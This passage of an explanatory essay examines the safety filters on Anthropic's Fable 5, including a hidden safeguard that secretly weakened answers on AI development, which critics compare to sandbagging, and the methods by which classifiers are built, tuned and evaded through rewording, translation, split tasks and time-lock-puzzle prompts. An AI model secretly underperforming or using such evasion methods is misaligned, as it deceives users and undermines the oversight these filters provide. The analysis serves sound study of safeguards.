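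Two commenters under the essay, neither of whom had test results, disagreed about how much this would hinder a serious opponent. One predicted that China would need only a few hours to learn to recognise the weakened answers and would then treat them as refusals. The other doubted this because someone who had never seen Fable's full ability at AI research might struggle to spot the difference.

The secrecy also harmed people who weren't its targets. Anthropic expected to weaken its answers to only about 3 requests in 10,000, but anyone who wrote machine learning code and got a poor answer had reason to wonder whether theirs was one of them. A visible filter that acted ten times as often would affect 30 requests in 10,000, but the people who sent the other 9,970 would know that they had received the model's normal answer. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers'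 work* records the complaint that users had paid for a model that didn't do what they expected. Lambert welcomed the change to a visible filter but added that it didn't fully restore trust.

Users also can't report mistakes they can't see. *Thoughts* credits complaints about earlier filters with making those filters more accurate. A hidden filter wouldn't be corrected this way, and Anthropic could widen its scope without outsiders noticing. One commenter described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning preprint, and wrote that the model's work was so good that only the notice revealed the switch.

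The objection that troubled safety researchers most was that Fable would behave like the models they worry about. They call a model "scheming" if it appears to cooperate while pursuing its own aim, and "sandbagging" if it deliberately performs below its ability. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". *Thoughts* acknowledges that Fable's case is different, because nothing had gone wrong with the model's own aims. Its developer had made it underperform, under a published, if obscure, policy. But the two cases look alike to the user.

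When Anthropic assessed whether a misaligned Claude could undermine research at another company, it relied in part on people there noticing clumsy or inexplicable behaviour, which it rated as only a weak protection. The hidden safeguard would have weakened that protection further by giving those people an innocent explanation for strangely poor work.

Anthropic chose visible filters for cybersecurity and biology but secret ones for AI development. *Thoughts* raises this puzzle in a footnote. If secrecy makes a filter harder to beat, the case for it should be strongest where evasion does the most harm. A secret filter could also work in cybersecurity, since Fable could pretend to try hard to find security holes in a service and report only trivial ones, or none.

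Differences between the subjects might explain part of this. A slightly weakened answer about a weapon may still help someone who wants one, whereas slightly slower code still slows a rival developer down. A false report that a program has no security holes could also leave an honest defender open to attack. But honest AI researchers are at risk too, since a subtly bad answer could lead them to publish a wrong result.

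Anthropic explained that it used a hidden filter because this let it launch sooner. For biology, it already had blocking classifiers, which it had run on all its recent frontier models. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic announced a visible filter for AI development the day after the launch. In the revised system card, the company says it launched sooner by putting the robustness and coverage of its classifiers first and leaving their precision for later. It could have made the same choice on June 9, though that would have interrupted more people whose work it didn't want to stop.

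## How is a filter tuned, and how much legitimate work does it stop?

Precision, which Anthropic (2026) left for later, is the share of a classifier's flags that are correct. Coverage is how much of the prohibited content the classifier catches, and robustness is how well it keeps catching that content when people disguise it. A developer who prioritizes coverage and robustness accepts that the filter will stop some permitted work.

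Anthropic has not published how it built its filter on AI development, but it probably used a method similar to the one for its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. It has described that method in detail, and it followed much the same steps when it revised Fable's biology filter in August 2026.

### From written rules to training examples

The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to permit and what to block. (Anthropic also uses the word for a separate document on Claude's values.) In the paper's chemical weapons example, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while the prohibited list includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted list essential for limiting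 mistaken refusals, because it gives the classifier harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

Tuning a filter starts with deciding what it should block. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), outside experts identify areas of concern, and the company then tests its policies by giving its models difficult prompts. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published a category of "high-risk dual use" work, which includes developing exploits (programs that take advantage of security holes). Security professionals and criminals both do this work every day. Anthropic writes that the difference is who does the work and with what authorisation, and that it expects Fable 5 to block such work until the company has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. If the filter stops a professional who has a client's permission, the classifier has applied Anthropic's rule as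 intended, and any mistake is in the rule itself.

A rule about AI development has the same difficulty with requests like the one about the slow kernel, because they may not mention the chip or the size of the cluster.

The developer then turns the rules into examples. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, to write requests for every category on both lists. The same model then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed any accidental refusals. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples instead of waiting for real ones.

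But a classifier trained this way learns from prompts written by a model, which may differ from what people actually ask. A synthetic request about pretraining might read like an exam question, whereas an engineer might paste in an error message and ask why a machine stops responding after a restart. Anthropic's researchers list training data that better represents real traffic as a possible improvement.

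The developer then makes variants of each example. Sharma and colleagues translated examples into other languages, paraphrased them, changed the standing instructions around them, added known jailbreaks (inputs made to get past a safeguard) and combined these changes. Each variant keeps the original's label because its meaning is the same. They varied both harmful and harmless examples. If only the harmful ones came in French or in an odd format, the classifier could learn to flag French or the format instead of the content.

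Anthropic also had a model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and invent new ones, including long conversations that build up to a prohibited request. For harmless examples, it added ordinary requests supplied by contractors rather than customers' conversations. Using more training data, more kinds of variation, or a larger model generally let the classifiers catch more attacks at the same false positive rate.

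### How the classifiers learn to score text

Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier for the input and another for the output. For the input classifier, they fine-tuned a language model to classify the whole input. They also trained it to block attempts to set up a code that would disguise the answer.

The output classifier has a harder task because it must judge an answer that the main model hasn't finished. It gives a score after every token, which is a word or part of a word, and each score is a prediction of whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Training minimises

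ℒ = λ·ℒ_NTP + Σ ℒ_BCE(*y*, *p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁ … *t*_*k*))

where the sum runs over every position *k* in the answer, *t*₁ … *t*_*k* are the tokens so far, and *y* is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. ℒ_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the right label. ℒ_NTP measures how well the classifier still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets how much that counts.

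The filter stops an answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold, and the service can't resume the answer if the next sentence is harmless. To match this, Sharma and colleagues gradually moved during training from using each token's own score to using the highest score so far. Because a single high score is enough, a long answer gives the classifier many chances to stop it by mistake. Someone who asks for a thousand lines of training code may be more likely to have the answer cut off partway than someone who asks for ten.

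### Choosing the threshold

The developer chooses how high a score must be to trigger a block. A lower threshold catches more prohibited requests but also stops more permitted ones.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within three fixed limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points for multi-turn conversations, and the system could wrongly flag at most 5% of single-turn requests. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the classifiers could raise the rate by at most 5 percentage points. A company that puts coverage first can use the same method with higher limits.

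The prototype from the first study refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because its designers cared mostly about stopping attacks. A later version enforcing the same rules refused about 1.74%, after better training, new thresholds and a longer list of permitted content. A third version, with a different constitution that covered only chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The last drop may come as much from the narrower subject as from better classifiers.

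The sample is also small. An extra 0.38% of 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations, so with sampling error the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues note that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, as one would expect, since harmless chemistry resembles the prohibited content more than a request for a poem does.

### The cheaper classifiers of 2026

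In the 2025 design, one classifier reads the question and the other reads the answer, so neither can compare the two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It used about 50% more computing than the older pair.

To reduce the computing needed, the team split the work between two stages. A classifier that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't interrupt the user, so that stage can flag far more exchanges than a filter that blocks on its own.

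The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. As the main model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers, and the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If *z*_*t* is the total at token *t*, training uses the average over the latest 16 tokens,

*z̄*_*t* = (*z*_*t* + *z*_*t*₋₁ + … + *z*_*t*₋₁₅) / 16,

so that one alarming word in a harmless sentence doesn't cause a flag. In deployment, a running average that favours recent tokens does the same job.

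Cunningham and colleagues also weighted each token in training in proportion to exp(*z̄*_*t*). Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push the paragraph's score towards 50%, because it comes before a harmful ending half the time. With the new weights, tokens that look harmless count for little, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless in both conversations. A confident false alarm counts heavily, which teaches the probe to avoid errors that would interrupt a legitimate user.

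If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

*z*_final = 0.55·*z*_probe + 0.45·*z*_classifier.

Anthropic ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. Out of every 10,000 requests, the probe sent about 550 to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 5. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with three earlier designs:

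| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The abstract presents the 0.05% refusal rate as a dramatic improvement, and the main text compares it with the 2025 study's 0.38%. But the team's own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of requests, so the new architecture doesn't account for most of the drop. The final system also refuses more requests than the two designs before it, although it takes far less compute and did better against attackers. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, so a filter with a low average refusal rate can still interrupt scientists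 more often.

The team set the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on Anthropic's own traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Two filters with the same false positive rate on a test collection can therefore differ by nearly a factor of two in use. Filters on AI development might differ even more, because everyday conversations probably contain little code for training large models.

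Work in another field supports adding a second check. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tests classifiers for chatbot behaviour linked to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions. On a set of 177 responses, 65.6% of a simple linear classifier's flags were correct. Requiring a language model to confirm each flag raised this to 96.6%. The two-stage system flagged 14.9% of responses, compared with 37.8% for the linear classifier alone, so it may also have missed more cases. The responses and behaviour tested also differ greatly from engineering requests, where a second classifier can confirm what a text is about but may still be unable to identify who wants it.

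### Corrections after release

Fable's biology filter is the best public example of a developer correcting a filter it had deliberately made too broad. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and that the alternative would have been to delay Fable for everyone by weeks or months.

Anthropic describes blocking a "safety margin" of content that is very likely harmless. Without a margin, a small error by the classifier or a slight rewording by the user could let a harmful request through. A wider margin makes the filter harder to evade but also blocks more harmless questions.

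Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, made new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In its tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports a similar figure for medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. None of these figures covers the filter on frontier LLM development.

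An 85% reduction in fallbacks means that, if the new classifier still catches everything the old one rightly caught, at most 15% of the launch version's fallbacks involved content that Anthropic now wants to block. The rest would then have been harmless under its revised rules. The true share of harmful requests could be a little higher if the new classifier misses some of them.

The reduction also shows that a filter stops legitimate work that the term "false positive" doesn't cover. Fable still routes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A chemist designing a new medicine is doing legitimate work, but blocking that chemist counts as correct because the rule covers all dual-use research. Anthropic proposes to solve this by giving vetted researchers access, which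 adjusting the filter's threshold can't replace.

The filter on AI development may have had fewer mistakes to remove than the first biology filter, which blocked nearly the whole subject. Anthropic says it aimed the AI development filter narrowly. It chose to launch both filters first and make them more precise later. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* notes that after the change to the AI development filter, the company promised to reduce false positives as fast as possible but gave no timeline. Anthropic had made a similar promise even for the hidden version, according to the original card's wording in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

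To correct a filter, a developer needs to find the requests it got wrong. Users report false positives, but people whose prohibited requests get through have no reason to complain. Anthropic therefore also looks for patterns across many conversations, for instance by summarising each one and reviewing an account's summaries together.

In a newer method, the main model checks its own conversation. Anthropic calls this self-assessment, and Business Today reported on it in October 2026. After Claude finishes a response, it writes a short note, invisible to the user, on whether the conversation involved potentially harmful activity. The note can include the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. Anthropic has run the system since June on every Claude model released since Fable 5.

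On Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both missed would not lower them. Self-assessment flags conversations for later investigation but can't block them, so Anthropic still relies on its other filters to stop requests as they happen.

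### How many flags are correct?

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, and for a monitoring system it may be. For a filter that blocks people, the figure can be disastrous if prohibited requests are rare. Precision depends on three quantities:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the share of all requests that the rules prohibit, *d* is the detection rate (the share of prohibited requests that the filter flags), and *f* is the false positive rate (the share of permitted requests that it flags). The top of the fraction represents correct flags, and the bottom represents all flags.

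Anthropic hasn't published these values for frontier LLM development, so any calculation is only an illustration. Suppose 0.01% of requests are prohibited (*b*), and the filter flags 90% of those (*d*) and 0.02% of permitted requests (*f*). Out of a million requests, 100 are prohibited and the filter flags 90 of them. It also flags about 200 of the 999,900 permitted ones. That makes about 290 flags, or roughly 0.03% of traffic, and 31% of the flags are correct.

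If *f* rises to 0.38%, the filter makes about 3,800 mistaken flags and the same 90 correct ones, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. The 0.38% comes from the chemistry study, where it was the increase in refusals, and serves here only as a realistic example of what a classifier can do. The result depends just as much on how common prohibited requests are:

| False positive rate (*f*) | Correct flags if *b* = 0.01% | Correct flags if *b* = 0.1% |
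|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 31% | 82% |
| 0.05% | 15% | 64% |
| 0.38% | 2% | 19% |

This table assumes a detection rate of 90%. Self-assessment has a detection rate of 78% and a false positive rate of 1%, so with *b* still at 0.01%, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct. Harmful conversations of all kinds are probably more common than 0.01%, which would raise that share, but the calculation shows why a developer might use such a system to choose what to investigate rather than to block answers.

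The first example matches Anthropic's early estimate that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but other values fit that estimate too. If 0.03% of requests were prohibited and *f* were only 0.003%, the filter would still flag about 0.03% of traffic, and 90% of its flags would be correct instead of 31%. Someone has to review a sample of the flags to find out which precision is closer to the real one.

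Anthropic defends charging for blocked requests by saying that it measures few false positives, which is ambiguous in the same way. A filter with an *f* of 0.02% wrongly blocks only one in 5,000 permitted requests, yet in the first example more than two-thirds of the people it blocks have done nothing that the rules prohibit. Precision is the more useful figure for a customer who has just paid for a refusal.

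A search for rare misuse can produce very few correct flags, even across a large amount of text. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review of about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 contractors. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check what the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing its defences, and the remaining 62 showed no clearly concerning misuse. The comparison is imperfect because contractors aren't typical customers and the search was for bioweapons misuse, not AI development.

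Small tests also can't show that a filter's false positive rate, *f*, is low enough. *SITO* (2026) is an outside test of a commercial service that detects harmful text. If 1% of messages were harmful, only 18–36% of the service's flags would be correct in three categories, including bullying. In three other categories, it flagged none of the harmless messages. But the test had only 115 to 118 harmless English examples in each of those, so the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%, and at that rate only about one flag in five would be correct. A large AI service needs a much lower rate. To show with 95% confidence that *f* is below 0.02%, a tester would have to send about 15,000 permitted requests and get no flags.

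### The effect on AI and safety researchers

Independent tests show that Fable 5's filters affect some subjects much more than others, though the results cover all the filters together and mostly concern scientific questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable's filters blocked. Fable's overall score was 75.14% with these answers included and 74.92% when blocked questions counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that many laboratories use to compare models, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the filters must have blocked at least 37% of the questions.

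A rough calculation from Anthropic's launch estimate, which Willison quotes, suggests that the AI development safeguard could regularly interrupt a few organisations while having a negligible effect on customers as a whole. If the 0.1% of organisations most affected together sent 0.1% of all requests, the safeguard would affect nearly a third of their requests. If they were heavy users and sent 1%, it would affect about 3%. The visible filter may interrupt them even more often.

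Evidence on actual mistakes comes mostly from individual complaints. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026), a critical essay from launch week, collects several. A developer typed "hi" in Claude Code and found that the conversation immediately switched to Opus 4.8, a problem other users reproduced. An immunologist reported that the filter flagged the word "cancer", and a botanist couldn't finish calculations about photosynthesis. Another developer was interrupted while trying to check the security of their own code.

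These cases show that Fable's filters sometimes wrongly flagged ordinary requests, but not how often, since people whose requests went through had nothing to report. Most of the cases also appear to involve the biology and cybersecurity filters. "Hi" may have been flagged because of other text that Claude Code sent with it.

When a filter blocks AI safety research, it can be hard to say whether the block is an error. Suppose a university team studies how a model's goals change during pretraining, and the filter stops its request for help with the training code. Anthropic's published scope includes pretraining pipelines and makes no exception for safety research, so the company could count as correct a block that the team would call a mistake. Readers can learn little from a false positive rate unless the developer also explains how it labels such cases.

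The precision formula also implies that flags on such a team's requests are less likely to be correct. Researchers who study small models may send no prohibited requests, in which case *b* is zero for them and every flag they receive is wrong, however accurate the filter is for other customers. Their false positive rate is also likely to be above average, because their code shares libraries, file names and vocabulary with a frontier laboratory's code. A commercial laboratory that builds large models sends more prohibited requests, so a larger share of the flags it receives are correct.

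Anthropic could answer much of this by publishing false positive rates for a few kinds of work, such as interpretability, fine-tuning small models and reproducing published papers. Now that the API labels refusals in the "frontier_llm" category, outsiders could measure part of it by submitting code from published safety research and counting the blocks, although Anthropic would charge them for each block.

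## Why can a reworded request get past a filter?

A filter can also make the opposite mistake and pass a request that its rules prohibit. Rewording can cause this because the same request can be written in many ways. The engineer with the slow kernel could type a command, a question or a complaint about running costs, in English or Portuguese, and the main model would write much the same code each time. But the filter scores each wording separately, so one version may exceed the threshold while another stays below it.

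A rewording only helps the sender if the main model can still follow it, and heavy disguise makes that harder. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using two attacks that broke a request into fragments and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The large difference between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

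A filter can miss a request that the model understands and follows. The filter may not have been trained on that form of language, it may have less computing power than the model, or it may read only one message of a longer task. These causes need different remedies.

### Wordings missing from the filter's training

*Jailbroken* (2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model learned to understand a kind of input in pretraining but its safety training didn't cover it. Pretraining includes a very wide range of languages, notations and styles, while safety training uses far fewer examples. A model may therefore be able to follow an unusual form of a request without having learned to refuse it.

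The paper studied refusal training, not separate filters. It also described a conflict between a model's goals of being helpful and being safe, which attackers can exploit by making helpfulness seem more important. A separate classifier largely avoids that conflict because it only produces a score. It can still have gaps in its training because it too learns from a limited set of examples.

Developers can fill some of these gaps by adding translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks to the training examples. But these changes can be combined, and ten kinds of change make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A classifier that handles each change alone may fail on a combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests this on safety-trained models by combining attack techniques that the models can resist one at a time.

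*Jailbroken* warns that scaling up the main model may widen the mismatch unless safety training expands too, and it calls for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### A filter with less computing power than the model

A service runs its filter on every request, so the filter has to be fast and use little compute. The main model is usually much larger and may also work through a problem in many steps before it answers. Some requests are so hard to understand that only the main model can interpret them.

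Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, turned this gap into a theorem. The six authors include the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum. Their result on input filters makes four assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the main model and has no access to the model's parameters when it judges a prompt.
- People send many different harmless prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them. Without this condition, a filter could succeed by blocking everything.
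- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computation, even with many machines working in parallel.
- One-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

Let *G* be any source of varied harmless prompts. The theorem states that there is a model *M*′ and a second source of prompts *G*′, about as fast as *G*, such that prompts from *G*′ make *M*′ give harmful answers and no filter that runs much faster than *M*′ can tell them apart from prompts from *G*.

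The proof uses a time-lock puzzle from 1996. The maker multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, then publishes *n* and a random number *r*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Without knowing the primes, a solver has to square *r*, square the result and so on, *t* times in a row. The maker can take a shortcut by first calculating *e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and then *r*^*e* mod *n*.

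For example, let *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. A solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, and ends at 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 20, gets a remainder of 4, and reaches the same answer by computing 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody knows a practical way to recover them from *n*.

*G*′ uses such a puzzle to conceal an instruction. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among possible next words. *G*′ replaces these numbers with the puzzle and an instruction encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Both look random to anyone without time to solve the puzzle, so the resulting prompt looks like an ordinary harmless prompt. Ball and colleagues design *M*′ to recover the numbers from the prompt, solve the puzzle, decrypt the instruction and follow it. If a faster filter could recognise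 these prompts, it could also distinguish an unsolved puzzle from random numbers, which the assumptions rule out.

Ball and colleagues also prove that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient output filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The harm in these answers appears only later, after far more computation than the model or the filter can do. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build if the harm in an answer is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a filter must miss readable instructions for making a weapon.

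### What the theorem doesn't prove

The model *M*′ was invented for the proof. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), concedes that the model's behaviour may be "contrived". Any user who follows the construction can quickly make a prompt that works against *M*′, but the theorem doesn't provide one that works against Claude or any other deployed model. It also doesn't estimate how many attempts an ordinary user would need to find one, or how often a given filter fails.

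Ball and colleagues argue that one bad model is enough to prove their point, because an outside party's filter should work for every model, whatever its internal design. This is a good argument for a regulator that must filter models it can't inspect, but it applies less well to Anthropic, which needs a filter for a model it trained and can examine.

The paper concludes that the resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. That goes beyond the theorem, which compares how long a filter and a model run and doesn't address how a company should divide its budget. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further still, concluding that there will always be a way through any wall. The input theorem only shows that some models have holes that weaker, external filters can't close.

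Small experiments suggest that the computing gap also matters outside the proof. Ball and colleagues found that simple disguises generally helped prohibited prompts pass two small public filters. Quanta Magazine describes another experiment, led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley, in which commercial models recovered and answered disguised requests. According to the magazine, the companies' filters had missed these requests, but Ball and colleagues describe the experiment as defeating safeguards inside the models. If Ball and colleagues are right, the experiment is weaker evidence about separate filters.

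A broader result doesn't depend on a computing gap. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev built on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of systems with a finite number of rules. The proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding a prompt that works. Vassilev recommends continually searching for weaknesses and updating the guardrails, so that finding the next weakness takes more resources than attackers have.

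### Tasks split across several messages

Even a filter that interprets every sentence correctly can miss a harmful project whose parts look harmless separately. Researchers call deliberately splitting a task this way a decomposition attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) built a test set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents and divided each into three to nine subtasks, with an average of six. To check that the subtasks looked harmless, its researchers ran three safety classifiers on each one without including the original task or the neighbouring subtasks.

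Reading the whole conversation helps a filter catch a harmful task that has been split into parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on 582 harmful conversations, each with its task split this way, and 583 harmless ones. When allowed to flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations, a monitor that read only the assistant's latest message caught 78% of the harmful ones, while one that read everything so far caught 96%.

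That allowance is far too high for a filter that blocks people. If one conversation in a thousand were prohibited and the better monitor used its full allowance, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

Reading the full conversation history also made the monitor flag too early. Pramod and colleagues marked the window in each conversation between the assistant's first harmful commitment and the moment it carried out the overall goal. The monitor's first flag fell inside this window in 33% of harmful conversations when it read only the latest message, but in 17% when it read the full history. When the team told it to use the history but judge only what the assistant was doing, the share rose to 43%.

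Most of the badly timed flags came before the window, often during preparation that did no direct harm. Monitors also reacted to harmful-sounding requests that the assistant refused. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the assistant's actions still flagged 28–48% of conversations in which it refused at the first harmful step. For a filter on AI development, the equivalent mistake would be blocking someone for setting up a project that never became prohibited.

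These results come from artificial conversations, all completed by one model, and Pramod and colleagues caution that they don't show how well a monitor would resist a deliberate adversary. They cite another test in which an agent spread hidden work over several code submissions. Showing the monitors more history didn't stop it, but a monitor that tracked suspicious signs as they accumulated did.

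Monitoring whole sessions also means watching users more closely, and it still misses work that someone spreads over several accounts or several companies' models. A company can link accounts on its own service if it has evidence that the same person uses them, but it usually can't read what that person asks a competitor's model.

### Stronger filters and their costs

A filter as capable as the main model would remove the computing gap that the input theorem depends on. If it did as much work on each request as the model does, it would roughly double the computing bill. The 2025 version of the paper adds that the developer would have to make sure the filter itself was aligned. A developer that already had an equally capable model it trusted could use that model instead of the main one.

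This objection matters most when the developer distrusts its own model. Anthropic's filter on AI development mainly guards against users, so the company could in principle use a second copy of the same model to screen requests. The copy could still misclassify requests written in forms of language that its filter training didn't include, and it couldn't take into account messages it hadn't received.

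A two-stage system uses less compute, but a request that the weaker first filter scores as harmless never reaches the stronger second one, so the first stage still has the computing gap. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk in one system by setting a low threshold for the first filter, which then sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

A probe, which reads the main model's internal activity, removes a different assumption, that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Once the main model has worked out what a disguised request means, a probe may be able to detect the result without repeating that work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 basic calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

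On about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information, the best probe tested let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. However, because the attempts were recorded beforehand, no attacker in that test could adapt to the probe. A probe also works only with the model whose activity it reads, and only someone with access to that model's internals can run it.

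An output filter doesn't need to interpret a disguised request, because the user eventually needs a usable answer, which the filter can check. Attackers respond by having the model disguise the answer too. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that such an answer can look harmless to a classifier that checks only the output. The exchange classifier closes part of this gap by also checking the conversation, but it takes more compute than the older pair of input and output classifiers.

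The evidence for this improvement is encouraging but limited. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older pair in about 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the exchange classifier in about 226,000. At the older pair's rate, 226,000 attempts would have turned up about 4, so finding only 2 could be luck. Testers also found four attacks that got the model to answer every target question despite the older pair, taking an average of 27 hours for each. They found only one such attack against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

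### Are AI development requests harder to filter than weapons requests?

There are good arguments that a reworded request can get past a filter on AI development, but these are not test results. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a filter on AI development has to separate prohibited work from ordinary programming, which uses almost the same words. As mkotlikov points out, a pretraining pipeline consists of parts such as a data loader and a plan for dividing work among machines, and "none of it carries a scale tag a classifier can read".

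A student and an engineer at a large laboratory can send an identical request about a slow kernel, so a filter that reads only the text must block both or neither. Harmless and harmful requests also overlap in biology, but a detailed plan for producing a weapon is dangerous whoever receives it, so much of the evidence is in the text.

More computing power doesn't solve this problem, because the prompt may not contain the information about purpose and scale. In the theorem, by contrast, the prompt contains a hidden instruction that a stronger filter could recover. The sender may only need to leave out a sentence about the cluster, rather than use a disguise that makes the model less capable. Judging the answer doesn't help either, since the finished kernel looks the same whoever requests it. Splitting the task also takes no special effort, because programmers routinely work on one component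 at a time.

In the system card, Anthropic describes its new safeguards as classifiers that trigger when they detect certain topics. Checking the topic first saves compute when filtering for biology, because most conversations aren't about biology. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI runs such a check before a classifier that uses more compute. A filter on AI development could save much less if it sent every programming question for a second check, since so many people use these models to write code.

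Cybersecurity is a closer comparison to AI development than biology is, because both involve ordinary code. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on its cybersecurity filter and said it would continue to block some benign or borderline requests. A similar margin for AI development could affect anyone who trains a model, even a small one.

Some frontier work is easier to recognise. Accelerator design has a specialised vocabulary, and a fault that occurs only on thousands of connected chips is hard to describe without mentioning them. Someone who leaves out those details may get advice that doesn't fit the real system. Frontier requests therefore overlap most with ordinary ones when the task works the same way at any scale, such as removing duplicate documents or speeding up a common calculation.

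A company building a frontier model also has to ask for help many times. If a filter caught each of its prohibited requests independently with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one flag in 100 such requests would be more than 99%. But one flag is weak evidence of prohibited work, because with a false positive rate of 0.02%, a university group that sent 10,000 permitted requests would have about an 86% chance of at least one flag. A developer would have to look at how often an account triggers the filter and what the flagged requests were for.

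## How well do filters hold when a request is translated or compressed?

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well Anthropic's filter on frontier LLM development handles translated or compressed requests. The evidence comes from filters for other content, such as hate speech and attacks on AI agents, and much more of it covers translation than compression. Either change can happen without bad intent. The engineer with the slow kernel may prefer to write in Portuguese, and the program that runs a coding agent may shorten a long conversation automatically.

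Translation is known as a way past safeguards largely because of a 2023 experiment. Translating prohibited prompts into little-used languages raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, as Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. That experiment tested a model's own refusals, and later work has also tested separate classifiers.

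### Detection rates by language

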